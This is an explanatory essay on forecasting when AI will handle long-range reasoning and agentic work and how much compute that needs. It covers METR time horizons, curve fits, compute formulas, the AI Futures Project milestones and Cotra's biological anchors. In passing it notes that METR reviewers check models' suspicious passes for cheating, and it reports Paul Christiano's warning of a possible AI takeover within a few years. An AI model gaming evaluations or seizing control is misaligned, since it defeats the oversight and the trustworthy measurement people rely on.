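# When AI Will Master Long-Range Reasoning and Agentic Work, and How Much Compute It Will Take

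## What is being forecast, and how task length and compute are measured

Forecasts of long-range reasoning and agentic work estimate when AI systems will carry out long chains of reasoning and long projects as well as human experts do. Long-range reasoning stays correct and on target over many dependent steps, as in a proof where line 80 is worthless if line 12 is false. Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal over many actions, using tools and correcting mistakes, with little human help. Most of the systems are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Adding software that lets a model run programs, open files and search the web turns it into an agent.

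*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure of task length most used in this debate. One of its tasks, answering a question by looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia, takes a person about a minute. Another takes a skilled programmer an eight-hour working day. The programmer is given a tool that tests trading strategies on past data and rewrites its slow parts to run on a graphics chip, aiming to make it 30 times faster without breaking any feature. The paper counts a month as 167 working hours but contains no task that long. An invented example would be to take over the same trading tool at an unfamiliar firm, find out from its users why they distrust the results, redesign it, and move years of data across while the old version keeps running. Unlike the day-long task, which has a clear target from the start, this one requires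 the programmer to work out what the target is, and a bad decision in the first week may not show until the fourth.

A large amount of work does not by itself make a task long in this sense. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complex system is different because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

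### Three senses of "breakthrough"

A forecaster who predicts a breakthrough may mean one of three things. The first is that an existing trend will reach a threshold that matters. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in this way when they projected that AI would reach month-long software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031, which would not require anything surprising to happen. The second is a jump above the trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, place Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, above that company's long-term trend. The third is a new method. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, uses the word in this sense and gives as examples the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, which learn through practice to work through a problem at length before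 answering.

Whether a forecast of a "breakthrough" is right can depend on what the word means. Suppose someone said in mid-2025 that no breakthrough would come before 2028. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, would succeed half the time on tasks about three and a half hours long. Two months later, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would do so on tasks of about twelve hours. If "breakthrough" meant reaching a full working day on this measure, the forecast failed within a year. If it meant a new method, the forecast had not yet failed, provided the gain came from more training of a familiar kind.

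Reasoning models, a new method, arrived partway through the 2019 to 2025 trend that Kwa and colleagues plotted. The trend's continuation may depend on more new methods, so a straight line on the chart doesn't prove that present methods are enough.

### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

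METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, under which two hours and eight hours average to four. The original study drew on more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Where METR has no usable human time, a researcher estimates one. Most of the longest tasks rely on these estimates. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of those.

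Next, the models attempt the same tasks, typically six to eight times each. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. On tasks with graded scores, the pass mark is based on the human experts' scores. Reviewers then check suspicious passes for cheating.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, to each model's successes against the logarithm of task length:

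p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

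With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours.

| Task length in human time | Chance of success on this curve |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 1 hour 11 minutes | 80% |
| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours (one month) | 17% |

The same model can therefore have a horizon of twelve hours or of little more than one, depending on how much reliability the user wants. This gap varies. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which means steeper curves than this one. The bottom row is extrapolated from the curve, because METR's suite at the time had no task over 30 hours. A curve with the same h but β = 1 would give a 7% success rate on month-long tasks.

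Better results on short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon in METR's fit. When METR reran the fit for Opus 4.6 on altered data in which the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, because the curve was steeper without the failures on trivial tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can find online lowered the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of the modelling decisions, and its confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction.

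Multiplying the human time for a task by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time. They found that difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are factors of ten. The best-known figure in the field is that horizons doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so some of those doublings were easier than others.

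The experts who are timed start each task without knowing the project, like a new hire or a freelancer. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held generally, an eight-hour task would take someone who knew the project between about half an hour and an hour and a half. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

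By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours on its existing tasks were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

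### Compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train or run a model. The quantities are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so six OOMs are a factor of a million.

Most training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter (the parameters are the model's adjustable numbers) to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how every parameter should change. Hence the usual approximation:

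training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, this gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26. Fifty thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 56 days to train it. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

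Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model tries tasks, and training adjusts it according to how its attempts score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The compute RL uses depends on the number of attempts and their length. If the invented model makes ten million attempts of 100,000 tokens each, it generates 10^12 tokens. At about eight operations per parameter per token (two to generate the attempt, six to learn from it), RL uses 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% of pretraining compute. If each attempt were a hundred times longer, RL would use more than three times as much compute as pretraining.

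Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses while working on a task, at about two operations per parameter per token. The invented model uses 8 × 10^17 FLOP on a million-token task, so its pretraining run took as much compute as 120 million such tasks. All these formulas leave out the compute needed to relate each token to the earlier text in view, which grows with the length of that text and can become significant on long tasks. Inference compute also affects test results, because a model that runs out of tokens may fail a task it could have finished. METR checks for this before it publishes a horizon.

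Effective compute accounts for improvements in how efficiently developers use raw operations. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic has called such gains "compute multipliers". If 2026 methods need a tenth of the compute that 2024 methods needed for the same performance, the invented run counts as 9.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 terms, a gain of one OOM with no added hardware. Using ten times the hardware as well would make the gain two OOMs. The multiplier is less well defined than the operation count because it depends on which measure of performance is held fixed. A technique could reduce the compute needed for predicting text by a factor of ten but reduce it much less for running a month-long project.

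The logarithmic scale can make uncertainty look smaller than it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks some ability needs between 10^26 and 10^32 effective FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, it would take six years to go from the bottom of that range to the top. At threefold a year, it would take more than twelve.

### The capabilities index and the milestones

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so forecasters also use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* presents it as a way to compare models over periods long enough for any one benchmark to saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which uses the same kind of curve as the time horizon but estimates each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores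 instead of human completion times. The expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallower slope and from 25% to 72% on the other. A single number works fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others; Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks. However, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons, so a rise in both measures is not independent evidence of progress. Anthropic has its own internal version of the index, the AECI.

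Much of the current debate is about when AI will reach two milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland and colleagues define the first, the Automated Coder, as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would give up its human programmers before it gave up using AI to code. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the higher milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The two differ largely in research taste, which *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes as skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them.

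Both definitions depend on what a company would choose, which can't be determined from a test score. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. A model could pass half of METR's month-long tasks, which all have clear success criteria, and still be a poor replacement for a team that spends much of its time deciding what to build. Both milestones also concern work inside AI companies, so a forecast for either one does not give a date for when AI will complete month-long projects in law or medicine.

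### Four views

Forecasters who expect the breakthrough within a year or two think that current methods, with growing help from AI in the research itself, will produce a Superhuman AI Researcher around 2027. Others think that enough compute would probably bring the breakthrough, but that nobody knows the amount to within several orders of magnitude, so the plausible dates span decades. Some think that current methods lack something essential, perhaps the ability to keep learning from experience, and that researchers will have to find a new method because more compute will not make up for the lack. Others expect benchmark scores to keep rising while real work changes far more slowly, because it involves missing context and goals that no program can score.

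## The view that the breakthrough is one or two years away

Forecasters who expect AI to match experts at long projects in 2027 or 2028 think it can do so without a new idea. They point out that METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and faster since 2023, and that only a few doublings separate today's models from month-long tasks. They add that AI now does a good part of the research behind the next model, so the doublings may come faster still. Several of them found during 2026 that they had been too cautious.

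### The record since 2019

METR's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is under four minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, o3 two hours that April, and Claude Opus 4.5 five hours and twenty minutes in November. Kwa and colleagues had published the first version of the series in March 2025. METR's January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, compares doubling times on the old and new sets of tasks (confidence intervals in brackets, where METR gives them):

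| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, about 7-fold if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. A forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting year the forecaster chooses.

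Part of the recent steepening comes from changes to METR's set of tasks. After METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones made the trend steeper, though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The top row hardly moved because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023.

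The growth rate holds up well even when the human times are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves were less reliable, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

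An essay on the January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated current growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (RL) made up a sizable share of compute spending. A company can multiply its RL budget many times over without spending much more in total only while that budget is a small share of the total.

The next result showed faster progress. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about twelve hours. (METR first published about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.) In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, looked back at a forecast from that January. Its median horizon for the best model at the end of the year was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance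 of more than 40. By early March, the forecast already seemed "much too conservative" to Cotra.

The confidence interval for the task length at which Opus 4.6 fails half the time ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate that length, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model mostly fails, and it was running out of them. Cotra noted that of the suite's 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

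Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for METR's series to give a useful number. METR added an early version of the model on 8 May and, in the same update, posted the warning about measurements above 16 hours. A measurement in that range shows that a model can do most of the tasks in the suite, but gives little idea of how far its abilities extend beyond them. In August, METR's page still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

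Kinniment and colleagues extended the range with longer tasks in their update of 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons* had therefore not arrived by late 2026. Cotra had given a one-in-five chance of models reaching about this level, though on different tasks. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the figure of a week is less certain than the figure of an hour from early 2025.

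The update also contains a few tasks that no program can score. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the results good enough to use. But they rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas a year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who extrapolates trends could see the improvement in designing evaluations as the start of another upward trend, but there are too few of these tasks to estimate its slope.

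### From a working day to a working month

A 2027 date assumes that the trend continues until the 50% horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of twelve hours in February 2026, so the horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.9, which is 3.8 more doublings. The second row repeats the calculation for 80% reliability, starting from the 1.2 hours given by the fitted curve for Opus 4.6.

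| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | One month reached, at 131 days per doubling | One month reached, at 196 days per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 hours (50% success) | 3.8 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 1.2 hours (80% success) | 7.1 | August 2028 | December 2029 |

The dispute over the doubling time shifts the forecast date for 50% success on month-long tasks by eight months. Uncertainty about the starting point shifts it by 16 months. The faster trend reaches month-long tasks in July 2026, which has already passed, if it starts from 66 hours, the top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. It reaches them in November 2027 if it starts from 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval.

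The November update allows a rough check. If the best models had a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, a one-month horizon is 2.1 doublings away, and at 3.6 months per doubling they would reach it around the middle of 2027. Kwa and colleagues originally projected a range beginning in 2028, so the projected date is now earlier by roughly a year or more.

This is a breakthrough in the first sense, a threshold reached on an existing trend. An Automated Coder is further off, and the AI Futures Project built its model to estimate how much longer it will take.

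### How the AI Futures Model turns a horizon into a date

The first version of the model, from December 2025, relates time horizon to effective compute. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the fitted relation gives the effective compute at which models should reach it. A simulation then estimates when a leading company will reach that level. The simulation includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that raises effective compute. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added a delay to this loop, so that a better algorithm helps only after the company has trained a new model with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulation.

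How soon the breakthrough comes depends heavily on whether the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute or faster. If growth is exponential, each doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute, while if it is superexponential, each doubling takes a smaller increase than the one before. One reason to expect superexponential growth is that a person who can run a two-year project can usually run a four-year one without learning much more, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-hour tasks requires learning to plan, check work and recover from mistakes.

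Suppose effective compute grows at a steady rate and the next doubling of the time horizon takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months in total, after which the horizon would be infinite. The table starts from the 80% horizon of 1.2 hours in February 2026.

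| 80% horizon an Automated Coder needs | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 working year | August 2029 | May 2028 |
| 3 working years | March 2030 | July 2028 |
| 100 working years | November 2031 | November 2028 |
| Longer than any finite length | Never | June 2029 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the date moves forward by 15 months in the first row and by three years in the third. A change that small would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data, and the data don't show which column is right. METR compared the two shapes on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The faster growth since 2023 looks more like the right-hand column, but it could also be a single change of slope that came with reasoning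 models.

The table also helps with the objection that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. Lifland and colleagues accept this as a serious weakness of the method. On the exponential view, a tenfold error in the required horizon shifts the date by 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. That is a large error in a two-year forecast, but it wouldn't move the date from 2028 to 2050. On the superexponential view, the shift is much smaller, and the trend reaches even an infinite horizon by a finite date.

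The proposed alternative was to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, because it has a clearer endpoint. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model puts the required uplift at 32, and using that figure here would add less than four months.

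This removes much of the uncertainty about the end point, but a good deal remains about the starting point. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The forecast uses 3.5 months instead because Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. An experiment by METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks those numbers are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Still, if the true figure in August was 1.2, the same calculation gives May 2029 instead of May 2028.

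Lifland and colleagues also tried anchoring the model to AI companies' revenue, and found it somewhat encouraging that all three anchors gave similar dates. This agreement doesn't support the dates if the remaining obstacle is a skill that neither long tasks nor faster coding reflects, such as knowing which evaluation is worth building. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives some reason to worry about that, because it finds far shorter horizons in companies' data on their own work.

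### How the project's forecasts moved

The authors publish separate medians for the Automated Coder, all conditional on companies going as fast as is technically feasible, or close to it.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

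The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several causes for the April change. Some came from new measurements: the project switched to Time Horizon 1.1, added Opus 4.6 and other new models, and shortened its estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the job of an Automated Coder requires. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. With a constant doubling time of four months, that cut brings the forecast forward by about six months.

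In April, Kokotajlo chose a one-year requirement and four-month doublings. Those inputs give August 2029 in the earlier table (top left cell), but Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028. Most of the difference presumably comes from acceleration, either in the horizon trend or through AI's help with research. A reader who accepts METR's trend but expects no acceleration would therefore forecast a date about a year later than Kokotajlo's.

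The medians don't show how wide these forecasts were. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Even within the group best known for short timelines, two of the three forecasters gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone was more than two decades away.

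On 10 November Lifland and colleagues announced that all of them now expected the higher milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. The largest cause of the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress there was running at about twice its earlier rate, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

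Lifland and colleagues took the assessment to mean that AI's contribution alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November, so they combined the model with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | What it extrapolates | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting research, at the recent pace of progress with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
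| Labour uplift | Workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research and development tasks | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | The growing speedup that comes with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more hardware | Some time in 2027 |
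| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only those simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Each of the two July dates has a later alternative based on different assumptions. For research taste, the date depends on whether the forecast allows for uncertainty in the parameters. For uplift per index point, the date is December assuming the self-reported speedups are accurate, and July assuming there was no meaningful automation a year earlier and all the speedup has come since. Davidson's model gives a 2027 date only if the software feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

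The six methods mostly point to 2027, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share much of their data. The automation figures come from Anthropic, which is also the company METR assessed, and two of the methods use workers' estimates of their own speedup. If those estimates are too high, or if something other than AI's help caused the recent burst of progress, several of the dates move later together.

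The filtered model's date deserves less weight than the rest. In the median simulation that passes the filter, AI's research taste already matches that of a typical human researcher in September 2026, and further automation produces the remaining progress. But the filter keeps only futures to which the model had assigned a very low probability. This may mean that the model's structure is wrong, which selecting its most extreme runs wouldn't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the dates moved later when the simulations also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

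Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but thinks some people have gone too far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz also considers many of the November revisions overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

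### Christiano's forecast

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, also gave a short forecast in November, but for an AI takeover. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a takeover possible within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. The two statements are compatible, since a takeover could become possible within a year and the cumulative risk could become high over three.

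Neither statement gives a date for the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher. But a takeover in 2027 would presumably require systems at least that capable, so Christiano is close to the AI Futures Project on how soon they could arrive. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds. Christiano wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better, and Lifland and colleagues want a pause or a substantial slowdown. If companies or governments agreed to either, the 2027 dates would no longer apply.

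## The view that the compute required is unknown over many orders of magnitude

The 2027 forecasts extrapolate what AI can do, while an older approach tries to estimate how much compute it would take to train expert-level AI. This approach assumes that current training methods would produce such AI if developers used enough compute. The estimates differ by more than ten orders of magnitude.

The best-known version of this view is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. It estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the algorithms of 2020. TAI means AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster, which is a higher bar than finishing a month-long software task. Cotra made six comparisons with biology, the "anchors", with medians from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP,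 and then estimated when someone could afford each amount. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the resulting forecast was a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Effective horizon length

Cotra treats training compute as the product of three numbers:

training compute = F × H × N

F is the compute the model uses per subjective second, which is the amount of experience a person would get through in one second. For a language model, a subjective second is about three tokens, because people read about three tokens per second. N is the number of samples the model learns from. H, the effective horizon length, is the average number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next token gets feedback on every token, so its H can be as short as a second.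 If a model learns only from whether a month-long project succeeded, its H is a month.

To estimate N, Cotra extrapolated from earlier machine learning, in which larger models need more samples. One worked example is a model that can master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Cotra assumes that this takes a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and that each sample is an hour of play.

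N = 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^10 samples

F × H × N = 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At the prices Cotra assumed, this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, which may be why nobody had done it.

If F and N stay fixed but each training signal takes a 30-day month of activity (2,592,000 seconds) instead of a second, H rises by a factor of about 2.6 million, and so does the compute required. That is an increase of 6.4 OOMs, which turns a requirement of 10^27 FLOP into 2.6 × 10^33. (Using METR's month of 167 working hours, the factor is about 600,000, or 5.8 OOMs.) Two forecasters could agree about the size of the model, the number of samples and the quality of the algorithms, and still be six OOMs apart. Cotra named H as the largest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible.

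The case for a long horizon starts with how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft agent, needed 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players train for a few years. Cotra thought TAI would have to learn new skills on the job about as efficiently as people do, and doubted that anyone could write such a good learning algorithm by hand. Ordinary training would instead have to produce a model with its own, faster way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution gave animals that ability by selecting among them over generations lasting months or years, and judging which of two models learns better might take about as long.

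The case for a short horizon is that developers may rarely need month-long samples. If a human overseer can recognise a good intermediate step, training can reward it immediately. Developers can break a long argument into short inferences that the model learns separately. Some skills, such as the rules of addition, carry over to longer problems without further training. Long-range lessons may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. Games of Dota average about 45 minutes, but OpenAI's agent learned strong play with a horizon of about two minutes, with fast combat tactics making up for mediocre strategy.

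The 6.4 OOMs therefore depend on every sample lasting a month. The table shows how that number changes if only some samples last a month and the rest last a second.

| Share of samples lasting a month | Average horizon | Extra compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 30 days | 6.4 OOMs |
| 1 in 100 | 7.2 hours | 4.4 OOMs |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.3 minutes | 2.4 OOMs |
| 1 in a million | 3.6 seconds | 0.6 OOMs |

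Cotra tried a similar calculation with timescales from one second to 32 years, each ten times longer than the last. The average horizon is 15 minutes if each timescale takes 80% of the samples left over by the shorter ones, and 4.4 years if each takes 20%. Changing this one guess moves the average by more than five orders of magnitude, and Cotra remained very uncertain about which sort of mixture was right.

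### The six anchors

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, samples of a year or more | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
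| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The short, medium and long horizon anchors differ only in H. All three assume a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

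For the Lifetime Anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP. Cotra then multiplied this by 1,000 to get a median of 10^27, partly because machines need much more data than people. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. Finally, Cotra reduced the probability of every amount below 10^27, reasoning that if TAI required so little compute, some company would probably have built it by 2020. This raised the median to 10^28.

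The Genome Anchor combines a very long horizon with only 750 million parameters, because evolution searched over compact genomes rather than whole brains. Cotra was sceptical because, if so few parameters were enough, a model that quickly masters new video games would have cost two or three million dollars in 2020, and nobody had built one despite various attempts.

Most of the computation in the Evolution Anchor comes from tiny animals. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures comparable to nematode worms were alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and multiplied the total by 10^16 seconds of evolution. The weights in the table add up to 90%. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even evolution's compute would not be enough, which the forecast treats as no TAI this century.

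The weights are judgements, and reasonable people could choose very different ones. Cotra gave an 80% probability that the Long Horizon Anchor, or something requiring less compute, would be enough, but could see how someone might say one third.

### The Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the compute required without relying on biology. Their Direct Approach uses scaling laws, formulas that predict a language model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of human writing, which no model can remove. The rest shrinks with more compute and measures how far the model's predictions are from the actual patterns of human text.

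Imagine an ideal judge who reads a text by a person, one token at a time, and has to work out whether a person or the model wrote it. On average, each token gives the judge an amount of evidence equal to the gap. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes ln(100), or about 4.6 units of evidence, so:

tokens the judge needs ≈ 4.6 / gap

Real readers are worse judges and need more text. If they could not tell the model's work from a person's over the full length of, say, a research report, the model could presumably write such reports as well as people do. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the compute needed to reach that point as an upper bound, because a model may become competent with less compute than near-perfect imitation requires.

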